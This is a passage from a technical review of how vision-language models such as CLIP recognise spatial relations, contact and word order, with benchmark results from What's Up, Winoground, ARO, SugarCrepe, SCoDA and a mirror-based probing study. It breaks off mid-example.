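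CLIP's embeddings also seem to encode position less consistently than colour. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested whether the difference between the embeddings for a mug on a table and a mug under it, for example, predicted the same difference for a bowl. These predictions were correct in only 9% of cases, compared with 61% for differences in colour.

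### Two circles and a narrow gap

Researchers can vary the gap between two plain circles without changing anything else. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues drew two filled circles of equal size and asked models either whether the circles were touching or whether they overlapped. The gap ranged from −0.25 diameters, a clear overlap, to 0.5 diameters, in steps of 0.05. With four circle sizes, four orientations and three image sizes, this made 768 pictures.

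| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.62 |

These averages look better than they are, because the circles are apart at 10 of the 16 gap sizes. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether the circles touch would be right 62.5% of the time.

Models generally did worst when the circles just touched or were 0.05 to 0.1 diameters apart. In a 640-pixel picture, 0.1 diameters would be 9 to 16 pixels, depending on the circles' size, so the 20-pixel gap above the saddle is only a little wider. GPT-4o still made mistakes when the circles were half a diameter apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "no" when the circles were close together, which is right for a narrow gap but wrong for a slight overlap. Larger images made little difference.

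The features may nevertheless contain the answer. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the image encoders of two small open models, one of which uses CLIP. The probes were right about the circles at least 99.47% of the time, so these encoders had kept information about the gap, at least for plain shapes on a white background. A saddle, with its straps, shadows and folds of clothing, is a harder case. The argument from cropping and labels shows why a network need not keep small gaps, but some evidently do.

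These scores date from 2024, and the models are several generations old. Letting a model reason at length did not help on BlindTest, the set of seven tasks from the same year that includes the circles. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.75%, and its "thinking" version averaged 71.59%.

### From mugs on tables to hidden contacts

Current models have nearly solved What's Up, a test with larger displacements. Kamath and colleagues took 820 photographs of household objects for it, in sets of four. In half of the sets, an object such as a mug is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the others, one object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. A tripod kept the camera in place. The model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

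*Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The first two rows of the table come from Kamath and colleagues, who also estimated the human score from 100 examples.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller and larger version | 31.0 and 26.1 |
| BLIP-VQA, the best of 18 models in 2023 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4 |
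| GPT-5 | 99.5 |
| People | 100.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 |

Kamath and colleagues partly blamed the training captions for the early failures. Spatial prepositions appeared in only 0.2% of captions in a large web collection, and "left" might mean the viewer's left or the subject's. Extra training on captions with prepositions helped little. Three years later, Deng and colleagues consider simple relations within a single picture largely solved.

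Other recent results are consistent with this. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.9% on the 206 photographs for which the right answer was "on" or "under". *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf model scored 95.6% on yes-or-no questions instead of questions with four options.

Older models score lower when they must get both pictures of a pair right. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), LLaVA-1.6-Mistral was right about 88.9% of the What's Up photographs, but it was right about both a photograph and its counterpart with the two objects swapped in only 78.3% of pairs.

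What's Up doesn't test small gaps, though. A mug under a table is far from where it would be on top, and no photograph shows it hovering just above the surface. A model can therefore choose "on" because the mug is high in the scene, without detecting contact. Rel3D and the circles are closer to the problem of the rider and the saddle.

Three commercial models of 2026 still had trouble judging contact when the picture was misleading. Dan tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on CueClash with little time to reason. Their accuracy on statements about touching was 13 to 50 points lower when touching objects looked separate in the picture, or separate objects appeared to meet, than when the picture matched the real layout. Opus 5.5 recognised only 10% of the contacts hidden behind another object. When given exact floor coordinates and precise definitions instead of a picture, all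 three models judged at least 99% of all statements correctly, so they could evidently apply the definition of touching once they had the layout.

The low score on hidden contacts is hard to interpret, because Dan did not show that the pictures contained enough information to answer. CueClash also leaves out near misses, because it counts two objects as apart only if the distance between them is more than half their smallest dimension. Its statements about touching therefore test whether models can recover depth and handle hidden parts, but not whether they notice a gap of a few centimetres.

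In 600 photographs from another test, CV-Bench, the models had to judge which of two objects is closer to a third, a problem more like the person behind the horse. In 119 of them, the object that looks closer to the third in the picture is really further from it. On these, accuracy was 19 points lower than on the rest for Opus 5.5 and 48 points lower for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 chose the object that only looked closer in 48% of the 119. Some of this drop may have other causes, since Dan did not match the two groups of photographs for difficulty.

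### Estimating contact directly

Some programs estimate where a person's body touches something, instead of leaving a classifier to infer it. HOT, a dataset and detector from 2023, marks the areas of contact in the photograph. DECO, from the same year, estimates whether each of the 6,890 points on a 3D model of the human body is touching anything. One part of its network analyses the scene, another finds the body parts, and a third combines their features.

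Bierling and colleagues improved DECO by replacing its image encoders with two large DINOv2 networks and comparing individual patches instead of one summary of the whole image. They tested both versions on DAMON, a collection of HOT's photographs with contact labels on the 3D body. In the table, precision is the percentage of predicted contact points that are correct, recall is the percentage of true contact points found, and F1 combines the two.

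| | DECO (2023) | DecoDINO (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Recall | 72.9 | 67.4 |
| F1 | 56.4 | 62.5 |
| Error in position | 18.7 cm | 15.9 cm |

The last row measures distance along the surface of the body, so it isn't directly comparable with the 13-centimetre gap above the saddle. But the estimates are coarse, since an error of 16 centimetres can put the contact on a rider's thigh instead of the seat.

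The programs also rely on a prior, much like a model that predicts the relation from the objects. Only 0.2% of DAMON's photographs show a person touching nothing, and in more than 80% the feet are touching something. Bierling and colleagues tested DECO on 20 difficult pictures and found that it often predicted foot contact for people who were jumping or lying down, and even for a scene with no person in it. When training DecoDINO, they gave more weight to rarely touched parts of the body. This reduced the false contacts, but the model still predicted foot contact in an empty scene. Because DAMON has so few pictures of people touching nothing, DecoDINO's F1 score is little evidence of whether it would recognise that a person is in mid-air.

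A classifier also has to match contact points to objects. A rider's feet touch the stirrups and a bystander's feet touch the ground, so "feet in contact" describes both. DecoDINO also predicts the object, with a recall of 79.8% but a precision of only 17.6%. Descriptions from a small vision-language model, prompted to say what the person was touching, were meant to help, but the F1 score for contact fell from 62.5 to 59.0 when they were added.

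Bierling and colleagues point to two other successors from 2025. InteractVLM uses a vision-language model to mark the contact areas in 2D, then transfers them to 3D models of the person and the object. PICO adds labels for the matching contact area on the object, so a program can fit the person and the object together.

Labelling thousands of body points by hand is expensive, so researchers have recently tried to avoid it. *InHabit* (2026) describes a method that automatically creates pictures of people in 3D scenes and calculates contact from the distance between the surfaces of the body and the scene. Adding these pictures to DAMON's training set improved DECO more than adding motion capture data did.

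*Reconstructing Humans and Objects in Interaction using Large Reconstruction Models* (2026) reconstructs the person and the object in 3D from a photograph and finds where they touch, without using contact labels. It reports competitive results. The contact it finds depends on the estimated depth, so placing a rider a few centimetres too far from the horse could show a gap where the two are actually touching.

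## Matching pictures to captions that differ in the relation

A model may detect that a person's legs touch a horse's sides and still fail to connect this with the word "riding". Researchers test this connection by giving a model pictures and captions that differ in the relation and having it match them. They can test contrastive models such as CLIP without extra training, because these models already score how well a caption fits a picture.

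### Replacing the subject, the verb or the object

SVO-Probes, the 2021 test by Hendricks and Nematzadeh, measures predicate recognition directly. The model receives one picture and a sentence, such as one about a girl lying on grass, and decides whether they match. In the pairs that don't match, the picture differs from the sentence in only the subject, the verb or the object. It may show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass, or a girl lying on a beach.

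The triples come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images that the models were also trained on. Hendricks and Nematzadeh kept only triples that occur there at least five times, so every combination in the sentences also appears in the training data. They found new pictures through Google's image search, then paid workers to check the pictures and write the sentences.

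The table shows the accuracy of their main model, which closely follows ViLBERT, an early network that processes a picture and a sentence together.

| Part that differs | Matching pairs accepted | Other pairs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Verb | 93.8 | 27.8 | 60.8 |
| Object | 94.4 | 52.4 | 73.4 |

A model that always answered "yes" would average 50. This one came close to always answering "yes" for verbs, accepting 72% of the pictures that showed the wrong action. Verbs were also hardest for the other six versions of the network. The best of them averaged 65.5 for verbs, 73.5 for subjects and 80.1 for objects.

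Rarity doesn't explain the difference. Hendricks and Nematzadeh sorted the triples by how often they occur in the training captions (fewer than 10 times, 10 to 200 times, or more), and verbs were hardest in every group. The replacement verbs weren't unusually close in meaning to the originals either. On a scale where identical words score 1, the average similarity was 0.29 for verbs, 0.27 for objects and 0.49 for subjects.

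Caption quality did matter. Web captions often fit their pictures only loosely, so a network trained on them may learn to accept any caption that is roughly right. Hendricks and Nematzadeh trained the same network on COCO, a smaller collection whose captions people wrote for the pictures. It rejected 55.5% of the pictures with the wrong verb, twice as many as after training on web captions. Part of the increase came from rejecting more pairs overall, since it also accepted only 75.2% of the matching pairs. Its overall average still rose from 64.3 to 68.0.

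Some verbs were much easier than others. "Lead" was among the ten easiest for the main model, while "cut" and "break" were among the hardest. But people also lead meetings and parades, so a good score on "lead" doesn't show that a model recognises someone leading a horse.

*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) proposes testing the model on the same sentences by having it fill in a missing verb instead of answering yes or no. This avoids the bias towards "yes" but makes the verb easier to guess from the words alone. Even with the whole picture hidden, the correct verb was among the model's top five guesses about 60% of the time.

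### Two pictures and two captions

In Winoground, by Thrush and colleagues, the two captions for each pair of pictures contain the same words. One example pairs "a person sits and a dog stands" with "a person stands and a dog sits". The model scores each caption against each picture, which gives four scores. Here is a made-up set:

| | Picture A (person sits) | Picture B (person stands) |
|---|---|---|
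| "a person sits and a dog stands" | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| "a person stands and a dog sits" | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The text score measures whether the model chooses the right caption for both pictures. The model passes here, since 0.31 is more than 0.30 for picture A and 0.27 is more than 0.26 for picture B. The image score measures whether it chooses the right picture for both captions. The model fails here, because picture A also scores higher than picture B for the second caption (0.30 against 0.27). The group score requires the model to pass both tests, so it is zero for this example.

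Guessing gives 25% on both the text score and the image score, because each requires two correct choices between two options. The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. If the four scores are random, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two, and only one pair is correct, so guessing gives 1/6, or 16.7%.

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022 reached the group score expected from random guessing. The best, VinVL, scored 14.50, and CLIP scored 8.00. People scored 85.50, although they saw only one picture and one caption at a time and answered whether the two matched.

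A model can score below chance if it tends to rate the same picture higher for both captions. Choosing a picture at random for each caption gets both right in a quarter of the examples, but choosing the same picture for both always gets one wrong. Models did this most with pictures from the same photo series, which often show the same people against a similar background. Most of the models had a group score of zero on these, compared with 91.30 for people.

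Examples whose captions swap relation words were not consistently harder than those whose captions swap objects. CLIP had a text score of 22.75 on relation words and 34.75 on objects, but VinVL scored almost the same on both (37.77 and 36.88).

### What else Winoground demands

A model can also fail on Winoground for reasons unrelated to who does what. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) labelled the other difficulties in all 400 examples. In 38 of them, the deciding detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, such as the colour of someone's eyes. A very unusual picture appears in 56, and 50 have an odd caption, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. These groups overlap. Other examples require background knowledge, including one that can only be solved by reading French.

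CLIP's image and group scores were zero on the 38 examples with hard-to-see details. Those failures may simply reflect the low resolution of its input.

But 171 examples had none of these difficulties, and the models did badly on them too. CLIP beat guessing on all three scores only for examples whose captions differ in more than how the same things are arranged. In these examples, a word may be part of an idiom, such as "fishing for compliments", or change meaning between the captions.

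Diwan and colleagues tested whether the shared words were the problem by rewriting the captions with synonyms, paraphrases and translations into German and back, so that the two captions in an example no longer had all their words in common. Adding these versions raised CLIP's group score only from 9.50 to 9.75. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty probably lies in linking the text to the picture, since the models' text features often distinguished the two meanings.

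The models also searched all 800 captions for the one that fits each picture. CLIP ranked the correct caption in its top ten for 78.4% of the pictures but put it first for only 27.4%. So it usually recognised what a picture was about, even when it couldn't choose between the two captions that differed in the relation. LXMERT, which was trained on far fewer pictures, ranked the correct caption in its top ten for only 15.6%. Its low Winoground score is weak evidence about how it handles relations, because it often failed to find even the right topic.

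### Whether the group score is too strict

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score understates what models can do. They propose comparing the total score of the correct pairings with that of the wrong ones instead. In the sitting and standing example, the correct pairings add up to 0.31 + 0.27 = 0.58 and the wrong ones to 0.30 + 0.26 = 0.56, so the model gets credit.

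This rule removes the effect of a model's tendency to score some pictures or captions higher whatever they are paired with. Suppose each score is the sum of three parts: one that depends only on the picture, one that depends only on the caption, and one that measures how well the two fit. Each total includes both pictures and both captions once, so the first two parts cancel when the totals are compared, leaving only the fit. In the example, the model's scores are strongly biased towards picture A and reflect the correct pairing much more weakly.

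| | Group score | Score with totals |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 |

GPT-4.1, a generative model from 2025, was the first model to exceed the human score of 85.5. Zhu and colleagues asked it whether a picture shows what a caption describes, and computed its scores from the probability that it answers "yes".

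The comparison with people is uneven because they were scored under the old rule, and random guessing scores three times as high under the new one. Subtracting the chance score and dividing by the difference between 100 and the chance score corrects for this. GPT-4.1's 91.38 and the human 85.5 then both become about 83. People might also do better under the new rule, but nobody scored them that way.

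With the same correction, CLIP scores 20 and SigLIP 34. Random variation over 400 examples is about 2.5 points, so CLIP's result is too far above chance to be luck. CLIP therefore has some information about these arrangements, but not much.

The new rule also depends on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures. A chatbot shown a single photograph doesn't have that information, and neither did the people in Thrush and colleagues' test. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the grouping and had SigLIP pair off all the pictures and captions at once, 44.38% of the pairings were right.

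They then had the models train on their own answers. A model first pairs the pictures and captions in each example, and the program keeps the examples where one pairing's total is clearly higher. The model trains on those pairings, the program relaxes the cut-off, and the cycle repeats, without anyone supplying the correct answers. SigLIP's score rose from 67.00 to 72.50 on Winoground. On What's Up, the test with mugs on and under tables, the method raised scores by up to 85.7% of their starting value. Each picture there comes with four captions and is matched by itself, so the new rule doesn't affect the scores and the gain must come from the training.

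### Winoground scores since 2022

Generative models have improved a great deal even under the original rule. The next table combines results from Thrush and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Bhattacharya (2026), *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*.

| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.5 | 50.5 | 36.5 |
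| Molmo-7B | 62.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 |
| Molmo-7B, further trained on hard negatives | 66.8 | 66.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with a list of relations | 76.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.75 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

None of these models reaches the human group score under the original rule. However, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, so the strongest current systems may well score higher.

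The list of relations comes from a program that parses each caption into triples. Qwen3-VL first picks out the triples it can find in the picture, then uses only those to judge the whole caption. The gain of 3.2 points is 13 more examples out of 400. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 27.5 to 20.3 when it received a full list of triples. Bhattacharya attributes the drop to the model relying on the list instead of the picture.

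Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object in the captions, which lowered Qwen3-VL's group score from 62.8 to 43.0 and CLIP's from 9.0 to 7.5. In some examples, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug", the swap turns each caption into the other, so a model that always identified the subject and object correctly would get every such example wrong. Many other captions don't turn into each other when swapped, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret, but Qwen3-VL clearly uses the subject and object roles more than CLIP does.

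### Models as bags of words

A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the term to models that treat "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" as nearly the same caption. Their test set, ARO (for attribution, relation and order), includes the relation test described earlier, in which the model chooses between a caption and its reversed form.

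CLIP was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over the different relations, its accuracy was 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. BLIP, which also compares pictures with text, was better at spatial relations (66%) than verbs (56%).

A third model, Flava, scored 25%. A true bag of words would score near 50%, because it would have no basis for choosing between the two word orders. Flava's scores must therefore depend on word order in some way, but they usually favour the wrong one. This makes "bag of words" only an approximate description. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) applies it, as its title indicates, only to CLIP's comparisons between pictures and text.

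Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked at retrieval to explain why standard tests had missed the problem. In retrieval, a model searches a large collection for the caption that fits a picture, or the picture that fits a caption. They shuffled the words in every caption, turning "the grass is eating the horse" into "eating the grass horse the", and most models did only slightly worse. The same happened when they cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them.

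Few captions in these collections share the same words, so a model can usually find the right one from the words alone. This supports the earlier argument about CLIP's training on random batches.

### Rejecting a caption without looking at the picture

Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd. Anyone can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture, and so can a program that has only learned which sentences are likely.

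Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, measured how much this helps while building a new test. They replaced one relation in a true caption with another and discarded replacements that made the sentence much less natural. GPT-2, an old language model that can't process pictures, still assigned the true caption a higher probability in 75% of cases where the captions were made up of objects and relations, so a program that ignored the pictures would have seemed quite good at recognising relations.

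SugarCrepe, which Hsieh and colleagues released in 2023, is meant to stop programs from picking the right caption without using the picture. Bhattacharya explains that a language model writes SugarCrepe's wrong captions to sound natural while replacing, swapping or adding objects, attributes and relations. Text-only programs then do no better than chance.

Removing the clue did not eliminate the weakness. Li, Huang and Tian (2026) found in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* that CLIP got 68.8% of SugarCrepe's relation captions right, where guessing would give 50%. Gandhi and colleagues report that its accuracy over the whole of SugarCrepe is 81.0%.

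The absurd wrong captions in ARO make the right ones easier to pick, so they don't explain why models failed the test. In one case, BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. But these captions are a serious problem for judging improvements, because a model could gain many points by learning to reject odd sentences without getting any better at recognising relations in pictures.

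### Training on wrong captions

If CLIP ignores word order because its training doesn't reward using it, training that rewards using it should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this with a version of CLIP called NegCLIP.

For every training caption, a program makes a hard negative, a wrong caption created by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "the zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". A batch of N pictures then has 2N captions, and the model has to pick the true caption for each picture from all 2N. The wrong captions have no matching pictures, so when the model matches captions to pictures, it uses only the N true captions. For every picture, the program also adds a similar one to the batch, chosen from its three nearest neighbours.

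Accuracy on ARO's relation test rose from 63% with CLIP to 81% with NegCLIP. In two further tests, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions of it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% on COCO and from 59% to 91% on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned pictures. NegCLIP remained about as good as CLIP at naming objects.

The extra training seems to have helped by making word order matter. It could hardly have supplied many missing combinations, because it used COCO, which has about 110,000 training pictures, compared with the 400 million in CLIP's original training.

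Some of the gain may have come from COCO's better captions instead. Li and colleagues trained CLIP on COCO without hard negatives. Its accuracy on the relation test rose from 58.7% to 64.3%, but its accuracy at picking out unscrambled captions fell from 54.1% to 49.1%. Their figures for the original CLIP differ somewhat from those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Better captions therefore account for perhaps a third of NegCLIP's gain on relations and none of its gain on word order.

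Besides using wrong captions, another way to make a model learn relations is to hide the words for them. Li and colleagues' own method, MACCO, hides the words for relations and attributes in a caption and trains the model to fill them in using the picture. It also hides parts of the picture and trains the model to fill them in using the caption. This made the model much better at distinguishing captions, with scores of 73.1% on ARO's relation test and 77.1% on SugarCrepe's relation captions. On What's Up, which tests whether a model can tell left from right and on from under, MACCO scored 43.2%, hardly better than CLIP's 41.8% or the 41.7% expected from guessing.

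Another weakness of NegCLIP's results is that the hard negatives in both training and testing are made by altering true captions, so a model can learn that altered captions are wrong. Researchers test for this with hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true. For example, "a person on horseback" is a hard positive for "a person riding a horse", and a model that understands the relation should score both above "a horse riding a person".

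Li and colleagues summarise *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) as showing that training on hard negatives, captions altered slightly to change their meaning, can make models oversensitive, so they wrongly rank captions with the same meaning. Gandhi and colleagues add that the reported gains are overstated because the usual tests contain no hard positives, captions altered without changing their meaning. NegCLIP shows that CLIP can quickly learn to account for word order, but its 81% score exaggerates how well it recognises relations.

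### One relation alone and in a full caption

When a model rejects a true caption such as "a brown dog is standing next to a red bicycle", it may have failed to recognise the relation, or recognised it but lost track of it in the longer sentence. Gandhi and colleagues built the SCoDA test to separate these two failures.

The captions are based on the scene graphs of about 4,000 Visual Genome pictures. For each caption, a program selected between 2 and 12 parts of a scene graph (objects, attributes and relations), and a language model wrote the caption from them. Each part also has its own short caption, such as "the sofa is in the living room" for a relation.

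For each part, the program makes one replacement and uses it in both the short caption and the full one. If it replaces "sofa" with "chair", the model first chooses between a short caption mentioning only a sofa and one mentioning only a chair, then between two full captions that differ in the same word. Guessing is right half the time in both. To remove text-only clues, Gandhi and colleagues discarded questions until three language programs did no better than chance. For captions with objects and relations, this left 31% of the original questions.

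They call accuracy on the short captions recognition. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy that disappears in the full captions:

gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions / accuracy on single parts)

If a model gets 80% of the parts right on their own but only 60% right in full captions, the gap is 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

For captions made of objects and relations, CLIP correctly answered 68.9% of the questions about single parts. These questions covered both objects and relations, so the figure isn't a score for relations alone. On full captions, CLIP's accuracy was 3.64% lower in relative terms, at about 66.4%. People correctly answered 93.8% of the single-part questions in a sample.

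Longer captions therefore lowered CLIP's score by 2.5 points, but it was already 25 points behind people on the shorter ones. Most of its errors on this test come from failing to recognise single parts rather than to combine them. However, replacing a relation tests predicate recognition and not role binding, so a model that cannot distinguish who is pushing whom could still do well on SCoDA.

The next table compares CLIP with six versions trained to handle such captions better. The figures for SCoDA are averages over three kinds of caption: objects with attributes, objects with relations, and objects with both. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

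| Model | SugarCrepe | Single parts | Gap (%) | Full captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 69.5 | 2.28 | 67.9 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 3.72 | 69.9 |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.7 | 70.8 | 1.14 | 70.0 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.8 | 3.02 | 70.6 |
| MACCO | 84.7 | 70.8 | 0.43 | 70.5 |
| CLIC | 84.0 | 70.8 | −0.75 | 71.3 |
| CLIP-CAE | 82.7 | 72.0 | 0.60 | 71.6 |

CE-CLIP, another model trained on hard negatives, gained the most on SugarCrepe, at 5.9 points. It also improved by 3.1 points at recognising single parts, but its gap widened from 2.28% to 3.72%, so it kept only about 2 of those points in full captions. The wider gap means that it lost more of what it recognised, though it still did better than the original CLIP on full captions.

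The six trained models rank in almost exactly the opposite order on SugarCrepe and on SCoDA's full captions. CE-CLIP is first on SugarCrepe and last on full captions, and the opposite is true of CLIP-CAE. The models differ by less than 2 points on full captions, so the reversal shouldn't be given too much weight. But a higher SugarCrepe score evidently didn't predict which of these models would handle long captions best.

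CLIC has a negative gap, meaning it did slightly better with full captions than with single parts. Its training includes hard positives as well as hard negatives. Its result fits the criticism that training on hard negatives alone makes a model more likely to reject any unfamiliar wording, although CLIC differs from the others in more ways than this.

Generative models did much better. Gandhi and colleagues scored them by how likely they were to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. For captions with objects and relations, Qwen3-VL-8B got 89.4% of the single parts right, about 4 percentage points below people, and its accuracy didn't drop on the full captions. Even Qwen3.5-2B, with only 2 billion parameters, got 89.8% of the single parts right.

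Captions with several relations remained harder. In a second SCoDA task, the model picks the true caption from five, and the four wrong ones all alter the same kind of part. When the wrong captions altered relations, each further relation in an object-relation caption lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for CLIP, 2.1 for NegCLIP, 3.0 for CE-CLIP and 2.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gandhi and colleagues also tested captions with all three kinds of part, where extra attributes made little difference to accuracy on relations. A long caption is thus harder mainly when it contains more relations.

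## Where the relation is lost inside the model

A low score on a caption test doesn't show whether CLIP never represented the relation, lost it in pooling, or still has it in a form that doesn't match the captions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou distinguished between the last two possibilities for left-right relations.

In a pooling failure, the patch features contain information about which object is on the left, but the pooled embedding doesn't, so a program has to use the patch features to recover it. In an access failure, the pooled embedding contains this information, but comparing the embedding with captions doesn't reveal it. A better way of comparing embeddings could be enough to fix this.

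### Splitting an embedding with a mirror

Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right and changes little else. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore embedded each photograph and its mirror image, then split the embedding into two parts:

even part = (photograph + mirror image) / 2

odd part = (photograph − mirror image) / 2

The photograph's embedding is the even part plus the odd part, and the mirror image's is the even part minus the odd part.

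In a made-up example where embeddings have only three numbers, a photograph of a mug to the left of a chair has the embedding (6, 3, 2), and its mirror image has (6, 1, 4). The even part of the photograph's embedding is (6, 2, 3) and the odd part is (0, 1, −1). A linear probe with the weights (0, 1, −1) gives 3 − 2 = 1 for the photograph and 1 − 4 = −3 for the mirror image, so its output distinguishes them.

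A caption's score is also a weighted sum of the picture's numbers. If "a mug to the left of a chair" has the embedding (5, 1, 1), the photograph scores 30 + 3 + 2 = 35 and the mirror image scores 30 + 1 + 4 = 35. The caption fits both pictures well because both contain a mug and a chair. But its embedding is at right angles to the odd part, so it can't favour either one, which would be an access failure.

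A photograph and its mirror image have the same even part, which is the part of the model's features that mirroring leaves unchanged. A weighted sum of the features can differ between the two pictures only because of the odd part, which changes sign. A probe given only the even part is therefore right exactly half the time. However, the odd part also depends on other things that a mirror reverses, such as lettering. A probe can use it to identify the arrangement only if mirroring the arrangement changes it in the same way from one photograph to the next.

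### Ten encoders and a million captions

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten pretrained CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders on the 206 What's Up photographs in which a small object is to the left or right of a chair or table. Linear probes on the odd part of the embedding were correct 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder. Probes on the full embedding were correct only 65% to 94% of the time, presumably because the even part adds variation unrelated to left and right.

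Captions did much worse. In the main test, an encoder had to score a photograph above its mirror image as a match for a caption. One encoder, DFN-B, did this 63.1% of the time, but it also scored the original photograph higher 62.1% of the time when the caption was false, so it apparently just scores ordinary photographs above mirrored ones. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

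Twenty-two pairs of caption phrasings, tried in case the wording was at fault, scored 48% to 56%. A further search covered a million captions for each encoder, with the best pair chosen on half of the objects and tested on the other half. Nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found a pair that was right about 68% of the time, but its wording is unnatural and begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket".

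The geometry explains why ordinary captions fail. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou predict a caption pair's accuracy from

accuracy = Φ(d / 2s)

Here d is the distance between the average "left" photograph and the average "right" photograph, measured along the direction that separates the two captions. The spread of the photographs along that direction is s, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2 and s = 1, accuracy would be Φ(1), or 84%. If the direction that separates the captions is almost at right angles to the difference between the photographs, d might be only 0.1, and accuracy would fall to 52%.

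The two directions were nearly at right angles in all ten encoders, with cosines no larger than 0.08. The formula's predictions for left and right differed from the measured accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average. When the best possible direction replaces the captions' direction, the formula predicts 93.5% accuracy for the same embeddings.

In the photographs used for the probes, the chair or table stays in the middle and only the small object moves. When the researchers located the objects with a detector, the small object's side of the frame gave the correct label for 101 of 102 pairs. The probes can therefore succeed even if the embedding records only that something is on the left, and not which of the two objects it is.

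### Objects that trade places

To remove that clue, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut pairs of objects out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background. Each of the 300 sets has four pictures, which show the first object to the right of, to the left of, above and below the second. The objects stay upright in all four. The "left" and "right" pictures use the same two positions, with the objects swapped. The table gives the range of accuracy across the ten encoders.

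| Task | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled embedding: side by side, or one above the other | 50 | 99.8 to 100 |
| Pooled embedding: which object is on the left | 50 | 46.3 to 58.7 |
| Pooled embedding: all four arrangements | 25 | 47.5 to 50.8 |
| Patch features: all four arrangements | 25 | 81.1 to 98.6 |

The probes identified the right arrangement almost exactly half the time, as they would if they could detect whether the objects were side by side but chose their order at random. More flexible probes did no better, even though they could detect an artificial signal of similar strength that the researchers had added to the embeddings. The only partial exception was an older version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50, which reached 61% to 63% in some variants of the test.

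Adding up vectors would produce this pattern. Suppose that every object contributes one vector for what it is and one for where it is, and that pooling adds them all together. A dog on the left and a sofa on the right give

dog + left + sofa + right

Swapping the dog and the sofa gives the same four vectors and so the same sum. If the dog is above the sofa, the sum contains "above" and "below" instead of "left" and "right", so it still shows that the arrangement is vertical. In the What's Up photographs, the chair stays in the middle and "left" changes to "right", so the sum changes. Real networks are more complicated, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave open why pooling loses the order.

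Results on ordinary, cluttered photographs were more like those for the pasted objects. On 1,224 questions about left and right from another test, VSR, probes on the pooled embedding scored 47.5% to 52.7%, no better than guessing. On the 635 of these questions about common pairs of objects, the probes scored 48% to 54%, and a method that used the patches scored 72% to 75%. The patches evidently keep information that pooling loses, although they are less reliable here than on a plain background.

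### Reading positions from the patches

The method that used the patches is also Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's proposed repair. It estimates where each named object is by comparing its name with every patch. Suppose a picture has three patches in a row, at horizontal positions −1, 0 and 1. Their similarities to "dog" are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and their similarities to "sofa" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying each similarity by its patch's position and averaging gives

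dog: (−0.4 + 0 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.1

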